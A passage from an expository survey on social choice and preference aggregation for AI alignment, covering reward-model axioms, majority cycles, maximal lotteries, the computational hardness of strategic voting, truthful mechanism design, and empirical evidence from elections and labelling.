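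The rule is tractable, but for m responses it may need to solve m(m + 1)/2 linear programmes, or about two million for 2,000 responses. It also assumes that each labeller's ranking comes from some linear reward. If that assumption fails, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference, and the rule then returns nothing.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) replaces the many programmes with one, which adds a separate correction to each response's score and minimises the total correction needed to satisfy the axioms. Whatever the labellers' rankings, some set of corrections satisfies them. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first sorts the responses by how many others beat each one, then drops the majority preferences that contradict this order, except the unanimous ones. With 2,000 responses and 768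 features, the programme has fewer than 5,000 variables.

The corrections exist only for responses that labellers have compared, so a developer must score new responses with the weights alone. Ideally, those weights would violate as few of the required preferences as possible. Finding them is again the problem of finding the best linear yes/no rule, because each required preference is a yes/no question about the difference between two responses' features. Nasipuri and colleagues write this problem as an integer programme, which they say cannot be solved efficiently. They then relax it by penalising the size of each shortfall instead of counting violations. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this penalty is a convenient substitute for a count. The guarantee covers the weights only together with the corrections.

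They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for people to rank. Each of 500 elections had five voters and four statements.

| Method | Unanimous preferences violated | All required preferences violated | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 17.51% | 50 minutes |
| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.59% | 5 minutes |
| Smallest correction plus charge for shortfalls | 0.44% | 1.39% | 12 minutes |

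The model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss used the same features and the same number of weights, so its poorer result comes from what that loss minimises. The figures count violations on the same comparisons used for fitting. A close fit is not surprising with 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage carries over to new responses.

### Cycles that no score can express

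No reward model can represent majority preferences that form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. To match these proportions under the Bradley-Terry formula, the winner of each pair must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model scores all three colours equally.

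Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle of this kind to show the benefits and limits of better features. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into a part that comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart and a part that comes from preferences no score can fit. Adding features reduces the first part but can increase the second, because responses that used to look identical may now form visible cycles.

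In their experiments, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, probably because of how they fitted the rewards. Adding features cannot raise the lowest loss a model could achieve, because the model can always ignore them.

### Maximal lotteries

If no single ranking fits, a developer can choose a lottery over responses. The majority margin between two responses is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if a response drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero against a response drawn from any other lottery.

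In the election with nine voters, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9. Its average margin against A is 3/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 3 = 0, because C beats A by 1 and B loses to A by 3. Its average margins against B and C are also zero. In the example with Ana, Bob and Carla, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of 1/3.

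If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare this with the Borda count in an election where three of five people rank blue, red, green and the other two rank red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's first choice, so the maximal lottery always picks it, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

The Kemeny rule and maximal lotteries use the same information, the majority margins, but a computer can find a maximal lottery in polynomial time by solving a single linear programme. Unlike rankings, two lotteries can be mixed to give another lottery, so the computer can improve its answer gradually.

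A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to write down the linear programme. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that uses no scalar reward, has maximal lotteries as its ideal solution. A preference model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and the language model learns to win these comparisons against earlier versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues describe this self-play as approaching the solution. This is a weaker guarantee than linear programming gives for a short list of responses.

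Maximal lotteries also have a better welfare guarantee than the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and others that assume labellers have utilities between 0 and 1 and answer by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each gap in utility multiplied by a number η. When η is large, labellers nearly always choose what they prefer. As η grows, the Borda winner's average utility can fall to about 1/η of the best possible, and perhaps lower. A maximal lottery guarantees about 2/η of the best possible, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more.

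These guarantees assume honest answers, but under maximal lotteries people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. By Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance, only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and certain to pick a unanimous favourite among three or more options. Maximal lotteries always pick a unanimous favourite but are not random dictatorships, so they are not strategyproof. In the example with five people, a random dictatorship would pick blue 60% of the time, while the maximal lottery picks it every time.

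The nine voters show how a lie can work. Take one of the three who rank the options B, C, A, and suppose she falsely claims to prefer C to B. The margin of B over C falls from 5 to 3, and the lottery changes as follows:

| Option, in her true order | Probability if she is honest | Probability if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| B | 11% | 14% |
| C | 33% | 43% |
| A | 56% | 43% |

A single false comparison makes her favourite and her second choice more likely and her last choice less likely, so she gains however strongly she feels about each option.

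A clear majority winner gives more protection against lying. Suppose x beats every other option, and a voter's lie makes y do so instead. The lie must have reversed the majority between x and y, so she ranked y above x when she truly prefers x, and the result is worse for her. To gain by lying, she has to create a tie or a cycle, which one voter can do only if some majority is very narrow.

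## Proofs about honesty and fast computation together

A voter who wants to create such a tie or cycle has to work out which false ballot will do it. If that were hard enough to compute, people might answer honestly because they couldn't find a useful lie. But hard computation can also undermine honesty, since VCG payments reward honest reports only if the computer finds the best outcome exactly.

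### Lies that are hard to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed computational hardness as a defence against manipulation. A voter who knows everyone else's ballot and wants a particular option to win may still be harmless in practice if working out the right ballot takes too long.

Their first result is discouraging. For many common rules, a simple procedure finds a ballot that makes the voter's chosen option win, whenever one exists. She puts that option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating her choice. In the earlier Borda example, Ana wants a to win, and the other two ballots give b 6 points, a 4, c 2 and d 0. With a on top of her ballot, a has 7 points. She can't put b second, because b would reach 8, but she can put c second and d third, which leaves b last and gives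 her lie, a, c, d, b. With ten options, the procedure needs at most about 100 checks, although there are 3.6 million possible ballots. It works because an option's score under these rules depends only on which options the voter ranks below it, so she can fill the places one at a time.

Bartholdi and colleagues found an exception in a method that chess federations use to break ties. Each option first gets a Copeland score, its pairwise wins minus its losses. If options tie, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Raising one option on a ballot can now help every option that has beaten it, so the voter can't decide each place on the ballot separately. The winner is still easy to compute, but finding a ballot that makes a given option win is NP-hard.

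The single transferable vote, which Ireland uses to elect its president, has the same property. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of that option's ballots to the voter's next remaining choice. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating this rule is NP-hard. Endriss (2009) presents this result in *Complexity of Voting* as the sequel to the 1989 paper.

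Suppose four voters rank A, B, C; three rank B, C, A; and five rank C, A, B. The rule eliminates B, and C beats A by 8 to 4. If one of the first four voters reports B, A, C instead, the rule eliminates A, and B beats C by 7 to 5, so her second choice wins instead of her last. With three options, she could have found this lie by trying all six possible rankings, but with many options, a change in one elimination can alter every later round.

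These proofs hold only if the number of options can grow. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, point out that a single voter can easily find her best lie when there are few options and she knows the other ballots. A labeller who ranks four responses has only 24 rankings to try. Coalitions can also find their best lies quickly if all voters have equal weight.

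Unequal weights can make the coalition's problem hard. Suppose each voter votes against one of three options, and the option with the least weight against it wins, with ties going to C. C already has a weight of 50 against it, and A and B have none. A coalition with weights of 31, 27, 19, 14 and 9 can make C win only by splitting into two groups that each weigh exactly 50, one voting against A and the other against B. Here 31 and 19 can vote against A and the rest against B, but splitting a long list of numbers into equal halves is NP-hard. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm found in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that weighted manipulation becomes hard at three, four or seven options, or never, depending on the rule. They combined this line of work in a journal article in 2007. This hardness would give little protection to a developer who weights labellers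 by the number of questions they answered, because a computer can split such small whole numbers quickly.

Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that, under weak assumptions, a rule that is hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate is also hard for a single voter who is unsure how others will vote. This is closer to a labeller's position, since labellers rarely see other people's answers. But some lies need no calculation. The woman in the example of three tied issues can only gain by answering "no", whatever anyone else says. Choosing a rule whose outcome is itself hard to compute, such as the Kemeny rule, would not stop her either, and the developer would have to solve the hard problem to announce a result.

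### How often random ballots reward a lie

NP-hardness shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Several researchers have therefore studied random elections, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved that lies succeed with non-negligible probability when there are three options. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended an earlier version of that result to four or more options, provided that the rule is neutral, meaning it treats all options alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed this condition.

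In the table, n is the number of voters, m is the number of options, and C and C′ are constants. The distance ε measures how far the rule is from one that never rewards lying. An ε of 0.1 means that the rule would have to pick a different winner for at least 10% of all possible sets of ballots to become one that never rewards lying.

| Theorem | Options | Event | Probability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
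| Friedgut and colleagues, neutral rules | 3 | A random voter gains by submitting a random ballot | C′ε²/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues, any rule | 3 | The same | Cε⁶/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues, neutral rules | 4 or more | Somebody can gain by lying | ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz, any rule | 3 or more | Somebody can gain by lying | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) |

Isaksson and colleagues treat each possible set of ballots as a point and join two points if they differ in one voter's ballot. Points with the same winner form a region, so every useful lie moves the ballots from one region to another. The researchers prove that places where three or more regions meet are fairly common. Around such a place, a few voters choose among at least three outcomes, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a useful lie nearby.

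They also show how to find a useful lie. If a computer picks a random voter and shuffles four neighbouring options on that person's ballot, the new ballot is a useful lie with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴). Over many random elections, the average number of guesses per success therefore grows at most polynomially in n, m and 1/ε. No rule far from dictatorship can make useful lies rarer than this bound, even if finding one is very hard in the worst case.

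The polynomials in these bounds can be so large that the bounds guarantee very little. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, about 6.5% of random elections with 1,000 voters and four options give somebody a reason to lie, because the two leading options are level or almost level. The bound of Isaksson and colleagues guarantees this for only about 5 × 10⁻³² of elections. Mossel and Rácz say that their own bound, which is smaller still, is not tight and that they did not try to optimise it. The theorems therefore refute a general hope but do not show how vulnerable a particular rule is to lying.

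Friedgut and colleagues list reasons why hardness might still offer some protection. Real preferences are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a few voters in each election can find a useful lie. If 55% of 1,000 voters share a first choice, for example, no single voter can change the winner under plurality. They also noted that the result for four or more options covered only neutral rules, which treat all options alike, but Mossel and Rácz have since extended it to rules that aren't neutral. This matters for AI because developers often exclude some outcomes. Mossel and Rácz give the example of a search engine in child-safe mode, which must treat some pages differently.

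### Payments after an approximate search

When finding the best outcome is intractable, a developer might use a fast approximate method and still apply the VCG payment formula. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows that this combination almost always gives people a reason to lie.

Suppose a developer can add two of three features to an assistant for two groups, each with four tasks. Feature A handles three tasks for each group, B handles all four of group 1's tasks and none of group 2's, and C does the reverse. Adding B and C would handle all eight tasks. A greedy method, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step, starts with A because it handles six tasks. B and C would then each add one more, so the method breaks the tie alphabetically and picks B, for a total of seven.

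If both groups are honest and value each task at 1, group 2 gets a value of 3 and pays nothing, because its presence doesn't make group 1 worse off. If group 2 falsely claims that A handles none of its tasks, the greedy method picks B first and then C. Group 2 then gets 4 and still pays nothing.

This lie made the outcome better for the groups as a whole. VCG payments tie each participant's net benefit to the total value of the outcome, so she gains whenever her lie leads the computer to an outcome with a higher total value.

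Such lies can also go wrong because people have to guess how others will report. In Nisan and Ronen's example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A flawed algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would gain by bidding just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid below her. If Alice bids below $1 million and Bob bids honestly, Carol wins, although she values the item least.

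Nisan and Ronen prove that the problem is nearly universal in combinatorial auctions, where people bid for bundles of items. A strategyproof VCG-based mechanism that uses an inexact algorithm sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. In a broad class of problems of assigning tasks at the lowest cost, strategyproof mechanisms with approximate algorithms can produce results arbitrarily far from the best.

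One safe approach is to limit the possible outcomes before seeing any reports, then find the exact best among them. Sun and colleagues did this in their experiments with language models by choosing from a fixed set of blended models. However, the set may not contain any good outcome.

Nisan and Ronen also propose a second-chance mechanism. Each participant reports her values and may submit an appeal, which proposes different reports for the algorithm to try. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original and proposed reports, then picks the outcome with the highest total value according to the original reports. In the example, group 2 could report honestly and ask the developer to try the greedy method as if A were useless to the group. The developer would find that B and C handle eight tasks, and choose them. Anyone who knows of a useful lie can therefore test it without lying. This assurance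 is weaker than strategyproofness because it depends on which lies participants know about and are able to test.

### A good algorithm and an honest mechanism, but not both

A fast mechanism that doesn't use VCG payments might succeed where they fail. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, gave the first significant proof that in some cases no fast mechanism succeeds. Their combinatorial public project problem generalises the example of the assistant's features. A planner must choose exactly k of m items for everyone, and each person's extra value from an item never increases as the planner adds others.

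*An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) shows how far the guaranteed total value falls when a mechanism must be both fast and strategyproof. If everyone is honest, the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best total value. With unlimited computing time, VCG payments achieve 100% and reward honesty. But under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast strategyproof mechanism can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total value without using randomness, where m is the number of possible features. With 10,000 features, that is about 1%.

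The proof has two steps. Papadimitriou and colleagues first show that every strategyproof mechanism for this problem resembles VCG. *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011) explains that, for two people, such a mechanism must be an affine maximiser. An affine maximiser fixes a set of possible outcomes and finds the exact best among them, possibly giving people different weights or some outcomes a bonus.

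The second step shows that no such set is both good and easy to search. A set that guarantees much more than the √m bound must contain a great many outcomes. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, the set then includes every combination of choices on some fairly large group of items, so finding its exact best outcome would solve the original hard problem for that group. The high VC dimension therefore makes an exact search intractable, and strategyproofness rules out an approximate one. In Qiu's theorem, a high VC dimension instead means that the developer needs more answers.

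Randomisation can make honesty and speed compatible if the planner may choose fewer than k items. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (Dughmi, 2011) gives a fast mechanism that achieves 63% of the best total on average and ensures that honesty maximises each person's expected benefit. It applies to a class of valuations that includes counts of completed tasks, as in the example above. If the planner must choose exactly k items, *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) shows that no fast mechanism of this kind can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Developers can usually accept "at most k features" in place of "exactly k", so a small change in the candidate space could decide whether honesty and speed are compatible.

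### Converting an algorithm when beliefs are known

The results so far require honesty to be each person's best strategy whatever others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker standard. It requires honesty to be best on average, assuming that the others are honest and that everyone knows the probability distribution of their values. In *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Hartline and Lucier (2009) prove that a developer can convert any algorithm into a mechanism that meets this standard, with almost no loss of average welfare, provided that each participant's preferences can be described by a single number.

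Suppose a developer can afford to support only some languages, and each language community reports how much it values support. Suitable payments can make honest reporting each community's best strategy exactly when a higher report never lowers that community's chance of getting support. Approximate algorithms can violate this condition. In the table, a community is equally likely to value support at 1, 2 or 3.

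| Value of support | Chance under the algorithm | Chance after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The chance of support falls as the report rises from 2 to 3, so the conversion treats these two reports alike. When a community reports 2 or 3, the mechanism replaces the report with a random draw from the two values and runs the algorithm on the result. Both reports now lead to support 60% of the time. If the developer charges 0.6 more for reporting 2 or 3 than for reporting 1, every community does best by reporting honestly, because the extra 0.4 chance of support is worth 0.4 to a community with a value of 1, 0.8 to one with a value of 2, and 1.2 to one with a value of 3. Average welfare rises from 1.00 to 1.07 because the communities that value support most get it more often.

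The redrawn reports have the same distribution as honest ones, so nothing changes on average for the other communities, and the developer can repair each community's chances separately. In practice, the developer has to estimate these chances by running the algorithm on sampled values, which adds a small loss that more computation can reduce. The guarantee covers only average welfare, so an algorithm that always achieved half of the best total might no longer do so in every case after conversion.

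Later work extended the method to people who value many outcomes differently. In *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, Bei and Huang (2010) made honesty approximately optimal when the distribution allows only a small number of possible preferences. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) made honesty exactly optimal on average, while reducing welfare by at most a chosen amount ε compared with the original algorithm.

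The main obstacle is the number of possible preferences. If each person values each of 30 features at either 0 or 1, there are about a billion possible sets of preferences. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019) prove in *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* that a conversion that can only run the algorithm and observe the results cannot avoid this problem in general. Even with one participant whose values for n goods are independent, any fast conversion must sometimes reduce welfare by a factor proportional to n^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 goods, ignoring constants. They also report an earlier theorem by Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier that no such conversion to full strategyproofness can approximately preserve an algorithm's worst-case guarantee.

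A developer who samples a population's preferences has a further difficulty, because the conversion assumes that the distribution of those preferences is already known. The developer could estimate it from earlier answers, but only if those answers were honest. The conversion also relies on payments, so the objections to charging people for influence apply to it.

### Mechanisms found by search

A developer could have a computer design a rule for the case at hand instead of looking for a general one. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm studied this idea, called automated mechanism design, for settings without payments. The computer gets a list of outcomes, the preferences each person might have and their probabilities, and looks for the best mechanism that rewards honesty. They proved that finding this mechanism is NP-hard if it cannot use chance.

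If the mechanism can choose outcomes at random, the problem becomes tractable. The computer chooses a probability for each outcome after each possible set of reports. Expected utility is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the requirement that no one gains by lying is a list of linear constraints, and linear programming finds the best mechanism. Allowing randomness never makes the best mechanism worse, and sometimes improves it. But the computer needs a separate lottery for every combination of reports. Ten people who each rank three options can submit about 60 million combinations, so the method suits small committees better than large samples.

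Neural networks avoid this list by learning a formula that turns reports into outcomes. An and Du describe RegretNet, an early system for auctions that uses one network to allocate the items and another to set the payments. Training raises the seller's revenue while penalising regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying.

To measure regret exactly, a computer would have to try every possible false bid. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids on each, there are 10³⁰ possible bids per bidder. The usual search starts from a few random false bids and repeatedly adjusts each one in whichever direction increases the bidder's gain. It then reports the largest gain it has found. The search can miss a better false bid if it stops early or reaches a bid that no small change improves, so its estimate can be too low but never too high.

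*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Its stronger search first finds the best lie about each item separately, then uses these lies, alone and combined, as starting points. The table shows average results for auctions with three bidders and ten items, where each bidder's value for an item is between 0 and 1.

| Network | Starting points in the original search | Regret in the original search | Regret in the stronger search | Revenue |
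|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer seemed to earn more than the other networks while giving bidders little reason to lie, but its regret was about 71 times the original figure. You et al. conclude that it probably earned the extra revenue by giving bidders more reason to lie. Its revenue of 6.18 assumes honest bids, so real bidders who found profitable lies might pay much less.

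The original search underestimated how much bidders could gain by lying to ALGnet. A bidder who lies about just one item can gain 0.0022 on average, more than the original search found with lies about all ten. Raising the number of adjustments from 100 to 2,000, with the same 300 starting points, increased the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0047. More computation can therefore correct the estimate, but for five bidders and ten items, a thorough search of the usual kind took 217 hours. The stronger search reached the same level in just over one hour. RegretNet's original search was already thorough, and its estimate barely changed.

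Even the stronger search gives only a lower limit on regret when there are too many possible lies to check. A developer who wants a guarantee can build honesty into the network instead. An and Du describe networks that derive both the allocation and the payments from a single convex function, so no bidder can gain by lying. For one bidder, this means offering a fixed menu of bundles and prices and giving her the option that is best for her according to her report. This approach narrows the choice of mechanisms. Researchers have also developed ways to prove limits on regret after training, but so far only in restricted settings.

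These networks are used to sell items to simulated bidders, not to choose a policy for a population. A labeller's preferences over a language model's responses may involve hundreds of features instead of ten items, so there would be many more possible lies that a search could miss.

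## Evidence from preference data, experiments with people and live systems

The proofs show that majorities can form a cycle, that people can gain by answering falsely, and that the best aggregate can take too long to find. Recorded votes, experiments and live rating systems give some idea of how often these problems occur.

### Majority cycles in recorded votes

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority. When one exists, the majorities at least agree on what should come first. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

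| Collection | Number of votes held | Average number of options | Average number of voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

The averages for the online polls include only polls with a Condorcet winner. Of the four, the online polls are closest to a labelling task because they have many options and few voters. But small groups often tie, and a tie for first place can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle.

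*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. In its broad collection, 86% of elections have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties with at least one other but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier option, forming a cycle. The collection includes Formula 1 and Tour de France results, so not all of its rankings are opinions. Of the elections that rank cities, only 37% have a Condorcet winner, 28% have an unbeaten option that ties, and the other 35% must contain a cycle.

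These shares are minimums, because a cycle can also form among options that all lose to the Condorcet winner. Such a cycle wouldn't affect who wins an election, but a reward model has to score the lower options too.

One of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner was for a school board seat in Oakland, California, in 2022. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The Kemeny rule would override the narrowest of these majorities and rank Hutchinson first, Resnick second and Manigo third. A maximal lottery would choose Hutchinson with probability 62%, Resnick with 5% and Manigo, who had the fewest first choices, with 33%. The choice of rule matters a great deal once there is a cycle, even with only three options.

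### Cycles among many responses

A language model can produce far more responses to a prompt than an election has candidates. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles then become almost certain under some assumptions about how people form rankings. With n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

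1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

In the simplest version, each labeller is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three labellers, any set of three responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 such sets, so there are about seven cycles on average. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets and about 9,000 cycles on average, so at least one is very likely.

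The theorem also covers the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. This model gives each response a weight and draws a person's first choice with probability proportional to the weights. It then draws the second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down the ranking. The theorem requires the weights to stay between fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

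A reward model would perfectly fit the large population described by Liu and colleagues' Luce model, although they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. A person drawn from this population prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights differ, the majority in a large enough population prefers the response with the higher weight in every pair, so the majority preferences contain no cycle.

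The cycles in the theorem therefore come from asking a fixed number of people about more and more responses. Suppose two responses have weights of 1.1 and 1. About 52% of the population prefers the first, but a panel of three labellers will prefer the second 46% of the time. Across many responses, such reversals produce cycles. A panel of 10,000 would almost never get this pair wrong. Most of these cycles are therefore sampling error if the labellers are a sample, as in Qiu's model, though the cycles are real if the labellers are the only people who matter, as in a small committee.

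More labellers would not remove a cycle that comes from opposed groups, like the one formed by Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings of three colours. To see how common such cycles might be, Liu and colleagues drew random population shares for the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these mixtures were cyclic. By comparison, 1.3% of the Scottish elections and 0.4% of the American ones lacked a Condorcet winner. Public opinion, at least about candidates for office, evidently produces fewer cycles than random mixtures do.

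A cycle somewhere among the responses also does not show how badly a reward model will perform. In the example with three random labellers, 17 of every 18 sets of three responses have no cycle. The avoidable loss that Dong and colleagues measure is more informative because it accounts for the size of the majorities. On ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of AI answers, they found that the part of this loss due to preferences that no score can fit rose with the number of features.

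That part of the loss can be positive even without a cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 69% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though every majority supports the order A, B, C.

Cycles are easy to find when very different criteria take the place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found them among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The "voters" were six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output. A subject counted as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the result does not show that most comparisons are cyclic. Using measures as voters is closer to a developer combining a few written principles than to one surveying a population.

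### Hard searches on real ballots

Real ballots often make the Kemeny rule easier to compute than its worst case suggests. In a 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat Tom Anderson, who beat Guy Gaskin. If every member of a group beats everyone outside it, the Kemeny rule ranks the whole group above everyone else. Any ranking that mixes the group with outsiders would disagree less with the ballots if the group moved to the top with its internal order unchanged.

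A computer therefore has to compare only the six possible orders of Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, instead of all 120 orders of the five candidates. The best order is Arab, Gordon, Worlobah, which overrides the majority of 15. For twenty options that divide into groups of at most four, the computer has to compare at most 120 orders instead of 2.4 billion billion. The search remains hard if one large cycle connects nearly all the options.

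Ali and Meilă (2012) compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*. They found that the best method depends on how strongly the voters agree, and that a quick test can show which case applies. A developer can therefore run this test on the ballots before deciding whether an exact search is worthwhile.

Finding a useful lie is also typically easier than in the worst case. Manipulating the single transferable vote is NP-hard, but *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that a computer could almost always easily find a successful lie for a single voter or prove that none existed. The study used both random ballots and ballots from real elections. Its results agree with the average-case theorems and are much more informative in practice than the theorems' tiny lower bounds.

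Walsh's manipulator knows all the other ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained tens of thousands of neural networks to vote with only partial information about the other votes, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably but had little success against instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, even though a voter with full information could often gain by lying under that rule.

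Not knowing other people's votes therefore protects against strategic voting more under some rules than under others. This is a concern for RLHF because ordinary reward models rank responses by the Borda count. The result doesn't apply directly, though, because the networks voted in small single-winner elections, while a labeller usually compares only two responses at a time.

### How often people misreport

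Two Pacific island countries have used versions of the Borda count in elections. Kiribati has used the ordinary count, while Nauru gives a candidate 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that document effective strategic voting in Kiribati. Voters in Nauru have tried the same tactics with far less success.

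Ana's false ballot shows why Nauru's version is harder to manipulate. Two voters rank four options b, a, c, d, and Ana ranks them a, b, c, d. Under Nauru's points, b beats a by 2.5 to 2 if Ana is honest. If she moves b to last place, b loses only a quarter of a point and still wins, by 2.25 to 2. Under the ordinary count, the same lie lowered b's score by two points and made a the winner. Nauru's rule is still not strategyproof, since the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

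Laboratory experiments suggest that people lie when it is easy to see how. In *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010), theories of strategic voting predicted participants' behaviour well in one-round elections, where a voter mainly has to judge which candidates can win. Under the single transferable vote, people mostly voted sincerely. Their honesty depended on whether they could work out a useful lie in a few moments, and that difficulty is a much lower barrier than NP-hardness.

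In large elections, few people may have a reason to lie even if many are willing to. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) used Japanese election results to estimate that 63% to 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. A strategic voter whose favourite is a serious contender has nothing to gain by switching. A low rate of false votes under one voting rule doesn't show that people would stay honest under another that rewarded lying more often.

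People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) studied applicants to psychology graduate programmes in Israel. A strategyproof procedure assigned the places, and applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding. Many ranked a place without funding above the same place with it, although the money came with no conditions. This was more common among weaker applicants, which suggests that some people misunderstood the procedure or thought ambitious rankings would hurt their chances.

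The way a mechanism presents choices can reduce such mistakes. In the experiments in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017), participants made the best choice more often when they took turns picking from what was left than when they submitted a ranking in advance, even though both procedures were strategyproof. A person picking in turn could see that she could take the best item left, while a person submitting a ranking had to trust that it would get her that item. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result that a strategyproof mechanism amounts to a personal menu suggests that an AI developer could show people the menu instead of asking for their preferences, but only if the menu is short enough to read.

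These experiments are better evidence about voters and applicants than about labellers, because a student cares which programme she attends, while a hired labeller may never use the model she helps to train.

### Public leaderboards for language models

The companies that build language models have a clearer reason to cheat in public rankings, because a high rank can bring them customers and investment. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which is better. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn their votes into a ranking.

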